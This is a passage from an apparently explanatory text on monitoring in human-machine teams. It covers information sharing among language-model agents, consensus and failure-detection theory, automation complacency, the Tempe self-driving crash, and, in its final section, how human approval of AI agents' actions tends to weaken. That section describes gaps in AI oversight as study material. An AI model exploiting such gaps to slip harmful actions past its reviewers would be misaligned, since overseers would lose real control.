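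Asking agents to be open helped, but it wasn't enough. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23% in an ordinary discussion, 37% when the researchers told the agents that their information differed, and 47% when the researchers told them to share everything. A short procedure did better on the 18 tasks. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents weighed the evidence and voted only after these rounds. This raised scores to between 73% and 80% in all three models tested, even though the researchers didn't tell the agents that anything was missing.

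Making one agent in four a dissenter had mixed effects. It raised GPT-4.1's score on the three tasks from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. The Gemini agents were already sharing information well on those tasks, and the dissenter apparently disrupted this.

The gains may be smaller on other tasks, because Gemini-2.5-Flash scored only 17.3% on the 18 tasks used to test the remedies, compared with 55% over all 65. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may share information better. Forced disclosure is also easy when each agent has about eight facts. An agent that monitors a hospital's server may have millions of log entries, and sending all of them just moves the problem to whoever has to read them. *Consilience* (2026), which addresses the same problem, describes existing methods for groups of language models as only partial solutions.

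In the three tasks that Li and colleagues also gave to people, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, while individuals who had all the facts scored 60.4%. Language models share this failing, so it would be risky to assume that mixed teams of people and models would avoid it.

### Whether everyone needs the same picture

Sharing often goes wrong, so one answer is to give everybody the same information from the start. Researchers who study control rooms and cockpits disagree about how far to take this. They use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is going on around you during a task.

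Mica Endsley's work is the usual starting point for the view that teams need shared awareness. Her 1995 definition, quoted in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (Humr, Canan and Demir, 2024), requires less than the term suggests. Each member's responsibilities determine what that member must be aware of, and where two members' responsibilities overlap, they should understand the overlap in the same way. Other writers require more. Humr and colleagues cite Nofi (2000), who defines shared awareness as a group understanding a given situation in the same way.

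In the theory of distributed situation awareness developed by Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines, and no member has all of it. Salmon, in *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, says that people see a situation differently even when they have the same information, because their goals, tasks and experience differ. He therefore recommends "compatible" awareness, in which the different views fit together. The designer's job is to work out who needs which information, when and in what form, and to make sure they get it. Salmon also attributes awareness to machines, and gives the example of an automated car that detected an obstacle ahead, did not inform the operator, and crashed.

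Experiments haven't settled the matter. Sørensen (2012), in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that distributed awareness correlated strongly with good performance in command-and-control teams, and that the more effective teams communicated more, but these are only correlations. *A comparison of shared and distributed situation awareness in teams* (2016) describes an experiment in which teams had to identify a rogue vehicle in traffic. Teams whose members had different views were less accurate than teams whose members all saw the same display, and communication between members did not change this. The result is evidence against the idea that team members can combine their views by talking, though it comes from only one task.

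The two sides disagree less than it seems, since neither Endsley nor Salmon wants every team member to know everything. In the pharmacy, the technician doesn't need to see the wards' requests and the pharmacist doesn't need the arm's motor temperature, but both need to know whether the arm has power. For other information, the team can use a common display or separate views. A common display avoids the hidden-profile problem because people don't have to tell each other what they see, but it gives the team only one viewpoint, so everyone misses whatever that viewpoint leaves out. Separate views let the team notice more, provided that somebody passes on what matters.

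### Knowing that the others know

The discussion so far has assumed that every message arrives. If messages can get lost, a team can never gain common knowledge of a fact by sending them. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose a manufacturer withdraws a medicine, and the software agent and the arm must both switch to the Recall plan. It would be dangerous for one to switch without the other, and the network sometimes loses messages. The agent sends "switch at noon" but can't tell whether the message arrived, so it waits for an acknowledgement. The arm's controller sends one but can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived, so it waits for that to be acknowledged too.

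Sending more messages cannot fix this. Suppose a procedure never let one switch alone, and consider the case in which both switch after the fewest messages have arrived. The sender of the last of these messages cannot tell whether it arrived, and so switches either way. The receiver must then also switch without it, or the sender would switch alone. Both therefore switch after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest. The only exception is a procedure in which both switch without any messages, whether or not there has been a recall.

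*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains this by showing that the two parties can't act together without risk unless they have common knowledge of the plan, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each acknowledgement adds only one more level. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages may always fail to arrive, no exchange, however long, can create common knowledge. The same holds if every message is certain to arrive but could take any length of time.

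The result does not depend on computing power or intelligence, so it applies equally to two doctors with unreliable pagers. It matters when an action is good only if others take it too. Most alarms are unaffected, because the recipient can act alone. The pharmacist, for example, can act on a warning about a wrong dose without knowing whether the sender knows that she received it.

Engineers deal with this in three ways, and each gives up something.

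They can accept a small risk. Suppose the network loses one message in ten, each independently, and the agent sends five copies and then switches whether or not it gets a reply. All five copies will be lost once in 100,000 attempts on average, and the agent will then switch alone. Losses are also seldom independent, since a cut cable stops all five copies.

They can also choose which mismatch to allow. If the arm switches as soon as it receives the message, and the agent switches only when it receives an acknowledgement, the arm may be in Recall while the agent is still in Routine, but never the reverse. If an arm in Recall does not fetch the withdrawn medicine, this mismatch wastes a few orders but harms nobody. However, somebody must find a harmless switching sequence for every joint change, and some changes have none.

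The remaining option is better equipment. If messages always arrive within a second and both parties have exactly synchronised clocks, a message marked "sent at 11:00:00" is common knowledge at 11:00:01. Halpern and Moses show that without synchronised clocks, even a tiny uncertainty about delivery time prevents common knowledge, because each further level of "knows that the other knows" takes a little longer to establish. Real clocks are never exactly synchronised, so the two parties will act up to a few milliseconds apart, which is close enough for most purposes.

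### Slow or stopped

An observer also learns from messages that don't arrive. Many systems rely on a heartbeat, a short signal that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the heartbeats stop, the observer suspects that the component has stopped too. But the observer can't distinguish a stopped component from one that is slow or whose messages are stuck in a queue.

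Suppose the arm's controller sends a heartbeat every second. Network congestion delays some of them, so that one gap in 10,000 lasts more than 3 seconds and one in 10 million lasts more than 10. There are 86,400 heartbeats in a day. The designer is choosing between two timeouts:

| | 3-second timeout | 10-second timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a real stop to the alarm | 2 to 3 seconds | 9 to 10 seconds |
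| False alarms | About 9 a day | About 1 every 4 months |

Whether the alarm should go off after 3 seconds or 10 depends on what it triggers. Nine false alarms a day are harmless if the program only checks the controller's status, but intolerable if each one sends a technician to the fenced zone. The program can also use both delays, checking the status after 3 seconds and sending a technician after 10.

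A timeout can avoid the trade-off only if the delay has a known upper limit. If every heartbeat takes at most half a second to arrive, consecutive heartbeats can't arrive more than 1.5 seconds apart, so a longer silence proves that something has stopped. The designer may be able to guarantee such a limit on a dedicated cable, but probably not on the hospital's general network, where traffic varies with what everybody else is doing.

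Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, worked out how much a team can do with suspicions that may be wrong. A failure detector gives each process in a network a current list of the others suspected of having stopped. They rate detectors on completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that stopped processes eventually end up on the lists for good, and accuracy limits how often a list includes a process that is still running.

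They also describe a way to improve accuracy over time. Whenever the observer finds that it has suspected a process that is still running, it lengthens the timeout for that process. If delays have a limit, even an unknown one, the timeout will eventually exceed it and the false alarms will stop. Until then there may be many false alarms, and nobody can tell when the last one has happened. Each correction also makes the observer slower to notice when a process has really stopped.

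A heartbeat shows only that the part of the machine sending it is running. The controller may keep sending it while the gripper is jammed, so it helps to make the heartbeat depend on the work itself, for example by sending it only after the arm has responded to a test command.

### Agreeing on one decision

Slow and stopped teammates cause more trouble when several observers must decide together. Suppose three monitors must agree on whether the arm continues or shuts down. If none could ever stop, each would send its vote to the others, wait for all the votes and follow the majority. But if one may have stopped, the others could wait forever for its vote. Going ahead without it is risky, because it may only be slow and have reached a different count.

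Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no clever procedure gets round this. Their conditions are exact:

- Every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes or how slowly a process may run, and there are no synchronised clocks.
- At most one process may stop, without warning.
- The processes follow fixed rules and do not toss coins.
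- Both decisions must be possible, and no two processes may decide differently.

Under these conditions, every procedure has some run in which the processes never decide.

The proof tracks whether the outcome is still open, meaning that either decision could follow. Some starting position must be open. We can line up the possible starting positions, from everyone voting to continue to everyone voting to shut down, so that neighbours differ in one monitor's vote. If no position were open, the outcome would flip somewhere between two neighbours. But if the monitor whose vote differs stops before it sends anything, the other two have the same information in both positions, so they must reach the same decision in both, which is a contradiction.

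An unlucky order of deliveries can then keep the outcome open forever, even though every message eventually arrives. A single delivery could settle it only if the outcome depended on what one monitor did at that moment. But that monitor might stop right then, and the others would have to decide without finding out what it had done.

The unlucky order has to continue forever to prevent a decision, and in real networks it does not. Practical systems therefore guarantee that no two processes decide differently, but not that the processes finish. Leslie Lamport's Paxos protocol, an influential design for keeping copies of a database consistent, takes this approach. It needs a majority to agree and can stall while messages are badly delayed. Other protocols let processes toss coins, which gives an endless run probability zero but sets no fixed limit on how long a decision takes.

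Chandra and Toueg found that a surprisingly weak failure detector can restore the guarantee. It is enough that a majority of processes keep running, that every stopped process is eventually suspected for good by some running process, and that from some point on nobody suspects one particular running process. The detector can keep wrongly suspecting all the other running processes.

A deadline might come before any of this helps. For that case, the designer can set a default safe state that needs no agreement. The arm stops by itself if it has received no joint decision within two seconds. This works because a stationary arm is harmless for a while, apart from the late medicines. An aircraft in flight and a ventilator have no equivalent safe state.

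The monitors may not need to agree. If an alarm from any one of them stops the arm, they don't have to resolve disagreements first, so the team sends fewer messages but has more false alarms.

### When yes and no are too few

Some difficulties remain even when monitors don't have to agree, because each must still give an opinion based on what has reached it so far. Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), in *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring in Distributed Systems*, showed that "yes" and "no" can be too few opinions.

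Suppose several controllers can drive the pharmacy's arm, and exactly one of the running controllers should be in charge. Each controller has its own monitor, which records the controller's status in a shared log, reads the other monitors' entries, and gives an opinion. It can't wait for the others, because they may have stopped. The team raises an alarm if any opinion is "no".

Suppose the first monitor to write to the record belongs to a standby controller. If no other controller is running, nobody is in charge, so the monitor must answer "no". A second monitor then writes that its own controller is in charge. The team is working as it should, but the first monitor has already raised a false alarm. If it had answered "yes", it would have missed the fault in the case where there was no second controller.

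Allowing monitors a third opinion solves the problem. Each monitor reports whether it found no controller in charge in the record, one, or at least two. The team goes by the highest report and raises an alarm unless that report is "one". The highest report is correct because no monitor can report too many controllers, and the last monitor to write sees all the other entries when it reads the record, so its own report is right.

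The problem arose because the correct answer can change back and forth as more information comes in. The requirement is violated with nobody in charge, met with one, and violated again with two. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that requirements whose answer can change more often need more verdicts, and that no fixed number is enough for all requirements. In *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone cite a later finding that even four verdicts do not keep such monitors consistent for every formula in linear temporal logic.

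Many engineers would avoid the problem by having the monitors report at fixed times and treating any that miss the deadline as stopped. Two opinions are then enough. But the deadline is another timeout, so a slow monitor counts as a stopped one, and the team may raise an alarm that a controller is missing when it is working normally.

### Records that lose the order of events

Observers who cannot share what they see during the work may still pool their records afterwards. Even with every log, an investigator may be unable to tell what happened, because separate logs without clock times do not show how the events in one fit between the events in another.

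One rule might be that the software agent must check each order before the arm moves. The agent's log contains one check and the arm's log contains one movement. Both logs would be the same if the arm had moved first, so they can't be used to tell whether the rule was followed. The designer could spot this gap before building anything, but no program can find every such gap, as Tripakis (2004) proved in *Undecidable Problems of Decentralized Observation and Control on Regular Languages*. Given a finite description of how a system can behave, a rule, and a list of which events each of two observers records, no algorithm can always decide whether their combined records are enough to tell if the system obeyed the rule.

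The proof turns on a puzzle. Imagine a labelling machine that runs two kinds of job. A faulty machine prints different letters from a healthy one:

| Job | Healthy machine prints | Faulty machine prints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | ab |
| 2 | ba | a |

One observer records the job numbers and another records the letters. After job 1 alone, the records reveal a fault because the letters are "ab" instead of "a". But after job 1 and then job 2, both machines have printed "aba". The records are then "1, 2" and "aba" for either machine, so they don't reveal the fault.

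To find out whether the records are always enough, the designer must determine whether any sequence of jobs makes the two outputs match. This is easy for the table here, but the general question is Post's correspondence problem, and Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm can solve it for every table. The difficulty depends on having at least two observers and no limit on the length of a run. With one observer, an algorithm can always decide the question.

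Clock times can distinguish a healthy machine from a faulty one in the example. A healthy machine starts job 1, prints "a", starts job 2 and prints "ba", whereas a faulty one prints "ab" before job 2 starts. If every entry has a reliable time, the investigator can merge the logs into one sequence. But if the two logs' clocks may disagree by 5 milliseconds, entries from different logs that are closer together than that could have happened in either order, and programs do a great deal in 5 milliseconds.

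Without common clocks, a designer can limit the length of a run, for instance by resetting the whole system to a known state after every batch. An algorithm can then compare all the possible runs, though their number grows quickly with the length. The designer can also prove that the records suffice for one particular system. Tripakis's theorem rules out a program that works for every system, but many individual systems are simple enough to analyse.

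### Paying for each message

Even with good clocks and a reliable network, observers may not have the bandwidth or battery power to send everything. In 2025, Catta and colleagues studied this problem for monitors with limited resources, each with its own requirements to check.

Their example is a smart home. One monitor, in the kitchen, detects whether the gas valve is open, a second detects whether the tenants are asleep, and a third watches the laundry area. The kitchen monitor has to check that the valve is never open while the tenants sleep, but it cannot observe the tenants. In one test run, they were asleep with the gas on. The kitchen monitor could not reach a verdict alone, but it correctly reported a violation after the monitors exchanged information.

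The monitors trade information. Each lists the facts it needs, up to a limit, and a central program called the orchestrator looks for a set of swaps within every monitor's budget. In a swap, two monitors each supply a kind of fact that the other lacks, such as whether the washing machine is running. These swaps last for a set number of events, after which the monitors that still need information negotiate again.

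The monitors also use six verdicts to separate what is known from what they cannot observe. A simpler monitor treats an event it cannot observe as one that did not happen. In another run, the tenants got up and the coffee machine started as it should, but the monitor that tracks the tenants could not observe the machine. With three verdicts it wrongly reported a violation, while with six it reported only a possible one.

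Monitors that shared facts reached a definite verdict on 9,020 of 10,000 randomly generated requirements, compared with 5,760 for monitors that did not. Random requirements may be harder or easier to check than those of a real household, so the size of the gain in practice is uncertain. Catta and colleagues prove that whenever a monitor that shares facts reports that its requirement holds or fails, a monitor with a full view would report the same. Their method is sound in this sense but not complete, because some violations still produce no definite verdict.

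Trading leaves gaps that sharing freely would not. If the monitor that tracks the tenants needs nothing from the kitchen, it has no reason to swap, and the kitchen monitor never receives the information that the tenants are asleep. A monitor also drops out once it has settled its own requirement, even if others still need its observations. The orchestrator waits for a message from every active monitor before it arranges any swaps. As written, the procedure has no timeout, so a single monitor that stopped without warning could leave all the others waiting.

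## Dividing the watching between people and machines

The monitors in the smart home were all programs and the crews Berman watched were all people, but in a mixed team the designer also has to decide who watches what. Programs are the obvious choice for anything that can be written as a rule. A program can check the pharmacy fridge's temperature against its limit every second for years. People are better at recognising trouble that no rule describes, such as a prescription that is within every limit but makes no sense for the patient.

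Many checks need the abilities of both people and machines. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes robots that inspect electronic components for cracks. The robots have more endurance than any human inspector and are sometimes more accurate, but they occasionally miss the finest cracks or mistake a grain of dust for a crack. People can often tell dust from a crack, so it seems natural to have a person check the machine's work, although this job gets harder as the machine gets better.

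### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

People who watch for rare events tend to notice fewer of them as time goes on. Psychologists have studied this vigilance decline since the 1940s. Watching can be hard work, so the decline isn't a matter of having too little to do. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people got worse at detecting hazards over time, and reported high workload and stress. They also did worse when the monitoring was more demanding.

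Automation complacency is a separate problem, in which a person who has found an automated system reliable checks it less. A break may help a tired observer recover, but it shouldn't reduce complacency much, because the machine is as reliable as before.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in four half-hour sessions of simulated flying. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed either low or high for some people, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures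 than people with the changeable one. The constant systems included both poor and good ones, so predictability seems to matter as well as quality.

When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so the complacency depended on having other work. This is a problem for designers, because automation is often supposed to free people for other work. A pharmacist who checks the software agent's orders while answering the phone is working under the same condition that led people to miss failures. Taking away the phone should help, although the simulated drive suggests that it won't always be enough.

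No designer would make a machine less reliable just to keep its observer alert, but a designer could hand the task back to the observer for ten minutes every hour, which would also keep her in practice. She would sometimes do the task worse than the machine, though, and her errors might do more harm than the extra alertness prevents.

### When the aid stays silent

Some machines help people to monitor by announcing what needs attention, but they can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice an event because the machine didn't announce it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contradictory evidence. Researchers call the tendency to make these errors automation bias.

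Skitka measured both kinds in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, which took a little over an hour altogether. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

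| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students who had never had one. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the 6 wrong instructions, although they could have found each error by checking the gauges or the map. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

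The aid still raised the overall score by five events in a hundred. If every event matters equally, this is a good reason to use it. The choice is harder if the aid tends to miss unusual events and those are also dangerous. A designer should therefore find out which events an aid misses as well as how many.

Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain these results very well. The students estimated on average that it announced 81% of the events, less than the actual 94%, and still didn't check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people, but it suggests that telling observers how often a machine fails may not be enough to make them check it.

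The students also appeared to gain nothing from checking less. They followed the target no better than students without the aid and found the work just as difficult.

### Whether a second person helps

Having two people watch the machine should help, because one may notice what the other misses. Skitka tested this in a further experiment with 48 pairs of students and 48 students who worked alone. In each pair, the pilot operated the joystick and the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, in place of a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

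The experiment did not detect any advantage for pairs over individuals. Across all conditions, the average was 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. But the scores varied so much that an experiment of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in omission errors only if it was at least about one error, which is more than half the average. If a co-pilot prevented a third of the omissions, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

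The missing benefit could be due to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people trying to spot brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. However, Skitka's own experiment counted only errors, so it couldn't show whether the pairs had checked less or had checked and overlooked the same things.

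In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey counted the checks directly. Thirty-six people operated a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another, and the operator could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. The operators had two other tasks at the same time. Some worked alone. The others each met a partner, who then sat at the next desk and checked the same diagnoses. A screen separated the partners, they weren't allowed to talk, and they knew that the researchers would evaluate only the team's result.

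| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 (78%) |
| A person with a partner | 85 (59%) |
| The pair together | 125 (87%) |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less than people working alone. A pair still covered slightly more than one person, but the difference was not statistically significant. If both partners had checked as much as people working alone, and had skipped cases independently, they would have covered about 137 cases.

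People working alone gradually checked more as they got used to the work, while people with a partner checked slightly less. The pairs had a clear lead in the first eight minutes, but it nearly vanished for most of the remaining 40. A short trial of a new two-person check could therefore make it look more useful than it will be after a month.

The automation in this experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many failures they would have found. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two similar experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team to be evaluated, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the two partners did no better than one person. But when people expected individual feedback after the experiment, they checked about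 as much as people working alone, and the pairs did better.

This is encouraging, because individual feedback is easy to give. A hospital could show each pharmacist how many errors she caught and how many she missed in the orders assigned to her. But the participants were expecting feedback on a single session, and the effect might fade over years of routine reports.

It also matters whether people feel responsible. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only in an analysis after the experiment. Feeling accountable may have made pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to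 feel accountable.

Some of these pilots also "remembered" seeing confirmation that had never been on the display. So when an investigator asks an observer whether she checked, her honest answer may be wrong.

Skitka tried other remedies in the experiment with pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did training students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, so students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It did not reduce omissions. This difference makes sense because a trained person can treat a wrong instruction as a cue to check, but gets no cue when the aid misses an event.

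### Checking after a robot

Both partners in the plant experiment were people. A 2023 experiment by Cymek and colleagues tested whether people also make less effort when their partner is a machine. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others checked boards after a robot arm had supposedly inspected them and marked the defects in red.

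The pictures were blurred except for a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person looked at and for how long. The boards had 96 defects. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed 5 of the 24 defects on the last 80.

People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet people in both groups uncovered almost all of each board, took their time and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot moved the square over the boards as usual but paid less attention to what it revealed. This is close to the "looking without seeing" that Dismukes and Berman described in pilots.

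Another possible explanation, unrelated to the partnership, is that the robot had made the remaining defects rare. Searchers tend to miss rare targets, an effect well known from baggage screening and mammography. People working alone found defects regularly throughout the experiment, while people working after the robot had nothing left to find on the first 240 boards. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving people working alone boards with almost no defects. If they also found only 3.3 of the five, rarity would explain the misses.

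The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Reminding people of their responsibility might reduce loafing, but it wouldn't make defects more common. Airports deal with rarity by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags. A pharmacy could similarly add a few false orders to the ones its pharmacist checks, provided that no false order can reach a ward if she misses it. The fake errors need to resemble real ones, or she will only get better at finding fakes.

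### Hiding the first answer

In the circuit-board experiment, people could see the robot's marks, but a designer could hide them until the person has finished. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared the two arrangements, though with a person as the first inspector. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images for rare targets alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

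When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither showed any sign of loafing. These pairs spent more time, covered more area and found more targets than people working alone, but they also raised more false alarms. When the second inspectors could see the marks, they spent significantly less time on the images than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. These pairs also found more targets than people working alone.

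Here a second person helped in both arrangements, unlike in the plant. One reason may be that Cymek's inspectors worked one after the other, with no competing task. However, Cymek summarises two earlier experiments on sequential quality control in a simulated chemical plant that did include competing tasks, and pairs found more faults than individuals in those too. Second inspectors who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner still checked much less, and they didn't put the effort they saved into the task for which they alone were responsible.

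A first inspector who makes obvious mistakes can keep the second one alert. In another study that Cymek describes, people proofread a document that somebody had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors when the previous reader had been highly reliable, but not when that reader had been careless. The same may be true of machines, so people might catch fewer of a machine's remaining errors after it improves.

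For a drug dose, it is easy to hide the software agent's answer from the pharmacist who checks it. She works out the dose from the prescription before the screen shows the agent's answer, and the system compares the two. She can't just agree with the agent, and if she is careless, the answers will usually differ. This takes longer than approving a number on a screen, so a hospital might use it only for the most dangerous drugs and a random sample of the others.

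Comparing separate answers from a person and a machine works less well for tasks with many acceptable answers. If each writes a treatment plan, the plans will differ in dozens of harmless ways, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. It may be better to ask the person to write down what the plan must include, then show her the machine's plan.

### What the car and its operator missed in Tempe

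In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. In *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)*, Stanton uses the crash to show how information can fail to pass between members of a human-machine team.

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its software had detected her, classifying her first as an unknown object, then as a car and then as a bicycle. But the car's automatic emergency brake had been disabled, and the car did not warn the operator that she needed to take control.

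The operator looked up about half a second before the crash and tried to swerve. At that speed, a car travels less than 9 metres in half a second and needs about 20 metres to stop, even with the brakes fully on. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. By their count, she looked down 204 times over 11.8 miles and had her eyes off the road for 6 minutes and 47 seconds, more than a quarter of the time. She told police she had been monitoring the self-driving system's interface and that neither of her phones was in use. Stanton notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board had not yet substantiated the police report.

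| | What it had observed | What it did not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| The car | An object ahead, whose type it kept changing | Any warning to the operator |
| The operator | Little of the road, because she was often looking down | Any sign of this to the car, which did not monitor her alertness |

The car and its operator were each other's backup. Because its emergency brake was off, the car depended on the operator to stop for an obstacle it had failed to deal with, while the operator, whose eyes were off the road, depended on the car to detect the obstacle. Either arrangement might have worked if the other member had been doing its part, but neither could detect that the other was not.

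The obvious remedy is to link the car's monitoring with the operator's. The car could have sounded an alarm as soon as it detected something in its path that it couldn't classify. This would have produced false alarms for plastic bags and shadows, and an operator who hears many false alarms may stop reacting. The car could also have watched the operator, and slowed down or stopped when she looked away for too long. A second person in the car might have helped too, though the experiments with pairs suggest giving each person a separate job, because if both are responsible for everything, each may leave it to the other. One could watch only the road while the other watched the interface.

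Stanton counts the elements of the situation that failed, including 9 of the 16 tasks, 5 of the 19 participants and objects involved, and 8 of the 26 pieces of information. Some were outside the car, such as the small, unlit sign that told pedestrians not to cross there. The counts depend on how finely the analyst divides the situation, so the analysis is more useful as a list of things to fix than as a measure of how bad the arrangement was.

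A related method looks for such failures before anything goes wrong. The analyst maps who has to tell whom what, breaks each link in turn and asks what would happen. Stanton describes its use on a Royal Navy training exercise in which a jet flies low over the sea to imitate a missile attacking a frigate. Breaking 19 links between people and 12 between tasks produced a list of 137 risks. In the pharmacy, one link runs from the floor sensor to the arm and another from the pharmacist to the software agent. By going through these links, the analyst could find that the agent never receives a rejection the pharmacist makes by telephone.

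Stanton says that most, if not all, accidents happen at least partly because somebody failed to communicate information. This is hard to dispute, mainly because in nearly every accident somebody lacked a fact that would have helped. But more communication isn't necessarily the best remedy. In Tempe, a working emergency brake might have prevented the death without the car telling the operator anything.

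### Machines that watch people

A car can monitor its driver with a camera that tracks her eyes or a sensor that detects her hands on the wheel. Some of the difficulties described above don't apply to these devices, because they don't get bored or complacent, however many miles pass without incident.

The designer still has to decide what counts as inattention. If the police count in Tempe is right, the operator's glances down averaged two seconds. An alarm that sounds only after three seconds might have missed most of them, while one that sounds after one second would go off whenever a driver checked her speed. It may be better to add up the time and sound the alarm when, for instance, a driver has looked away for 10 of the last 30 seconds.

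Gaze direction is ambiguous too. The operator said she was watching the system's interface, which was part of her job, and the police said she was watching her phone. If the interface and the phone are close together, a camera that tracks only her eyes will record the same thing in either case. The designer then has to choose between false alarms and misses, as with the pharmacy's floor sensor and the loaded trolley. The designer could instead move the interface up to the windscreen, so that the job never requires looking down.

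A person can also look at the right thing without taking it in, which is a harder problem. In the circuit-board experiment, people working with the robot looked at almost everything and still missed more defects. A device that recorded only where they looked would have rated them as fully attentive. To detect this kind of lapse, the machine needs a response that the person can give only if they have understood what they saw. It could occasionally ask a driver what is ahead, but the questions would distract the driver.

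Other machines are designed to measure mental state more directly. Rauffet also uses the workload estimates discussed earlier to decide when to give an operator extra assistance. This can help an operator who is too busy, but it also gives her another automated system to monitor when she has little attention to spare. If the assistance takes over part of her task, she needs to know which part.

Rauffet also describes a program that coaches a team from the outside. It follows the dialogue between two fighter pilots to check that they share an understanding of the situation. Such a program could detect that one pilot never acknowledged a message. It would be less likely to detect a mistake that both pilots agree on, because their dialogue would sound normal.

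Machines that watch people become much more important when there are fewer people to watch each other. Some proposals for airliners would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Cruise is the quiet part of the flight, and few of the monitoring lapses Berman recorded happened then. But a resting pilot can't catch the flying pilot's errors, and when an error was caught on Berman's flights, it was usually by the other pilot.

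Software could make some of those catches. It can compare the altitude set on the autopilot with the altitude that air traffic control assigned, if it receives both. The ground controller's mistake that a first officer overheard on one of Berman's flights would have been harder for software to catch, because it would need to follow the radio, track the other aircraft's position and detect that the instruction was wrong.

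The pilot who stays at the controls has a consistently reliable autopilot to watch and other tasks to do, as the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment did. Nobody is there to notice if he falls asleep or becomes ill, so the aircraft has to check on him. A button that he must press every few minutes would work as a heartbeat. However, it would show only that he can still press the button, just as the heartbeat from the arm's controller shows only that the part sending it still works. The system also needs a plan for when he doesn't press it, because waking the other pilot takes time and she will need a few minutes to understand the situation.

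### Overseeing AI agents

People who oversee AI agents often do the job these experiments show is difficult. Suppose a hospital's software agent can now write its own programs and send messages, and a technician must approve each action. She sees what the agent proposes before she forms a view of her own. The agent is nearly always right, she has other work, and she may assume somebody else would catch a serious mistake. If the agent proposes 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is harmful, she will see a harmful one about once a week and approve about a thousand harmless ones in between.

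None of the experiments above involved an AI agent of this kind, so their error rates may not carry over. In some ways the technician's task is harder than the participants' was. A person can see whether a gauge is in its red zone, but the technician may have no equivalent reading for whether a program is safe. An agent can also give a persuasive reason for an action, which the aid in Skitka's experiment could not.

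Asking her to approve fewer things would help. The agent could carry out harmless and reversible actions without approval, a program could block those that are never allowed, and she would decide on the rest. With five decisions a day, she would have time to think about each one and might reasonably reject one of them, so rejections would no longer be rare. But if the program classes a harmful action as harmless, she never sees it, just as the aid did not announce six events to the students who used it.

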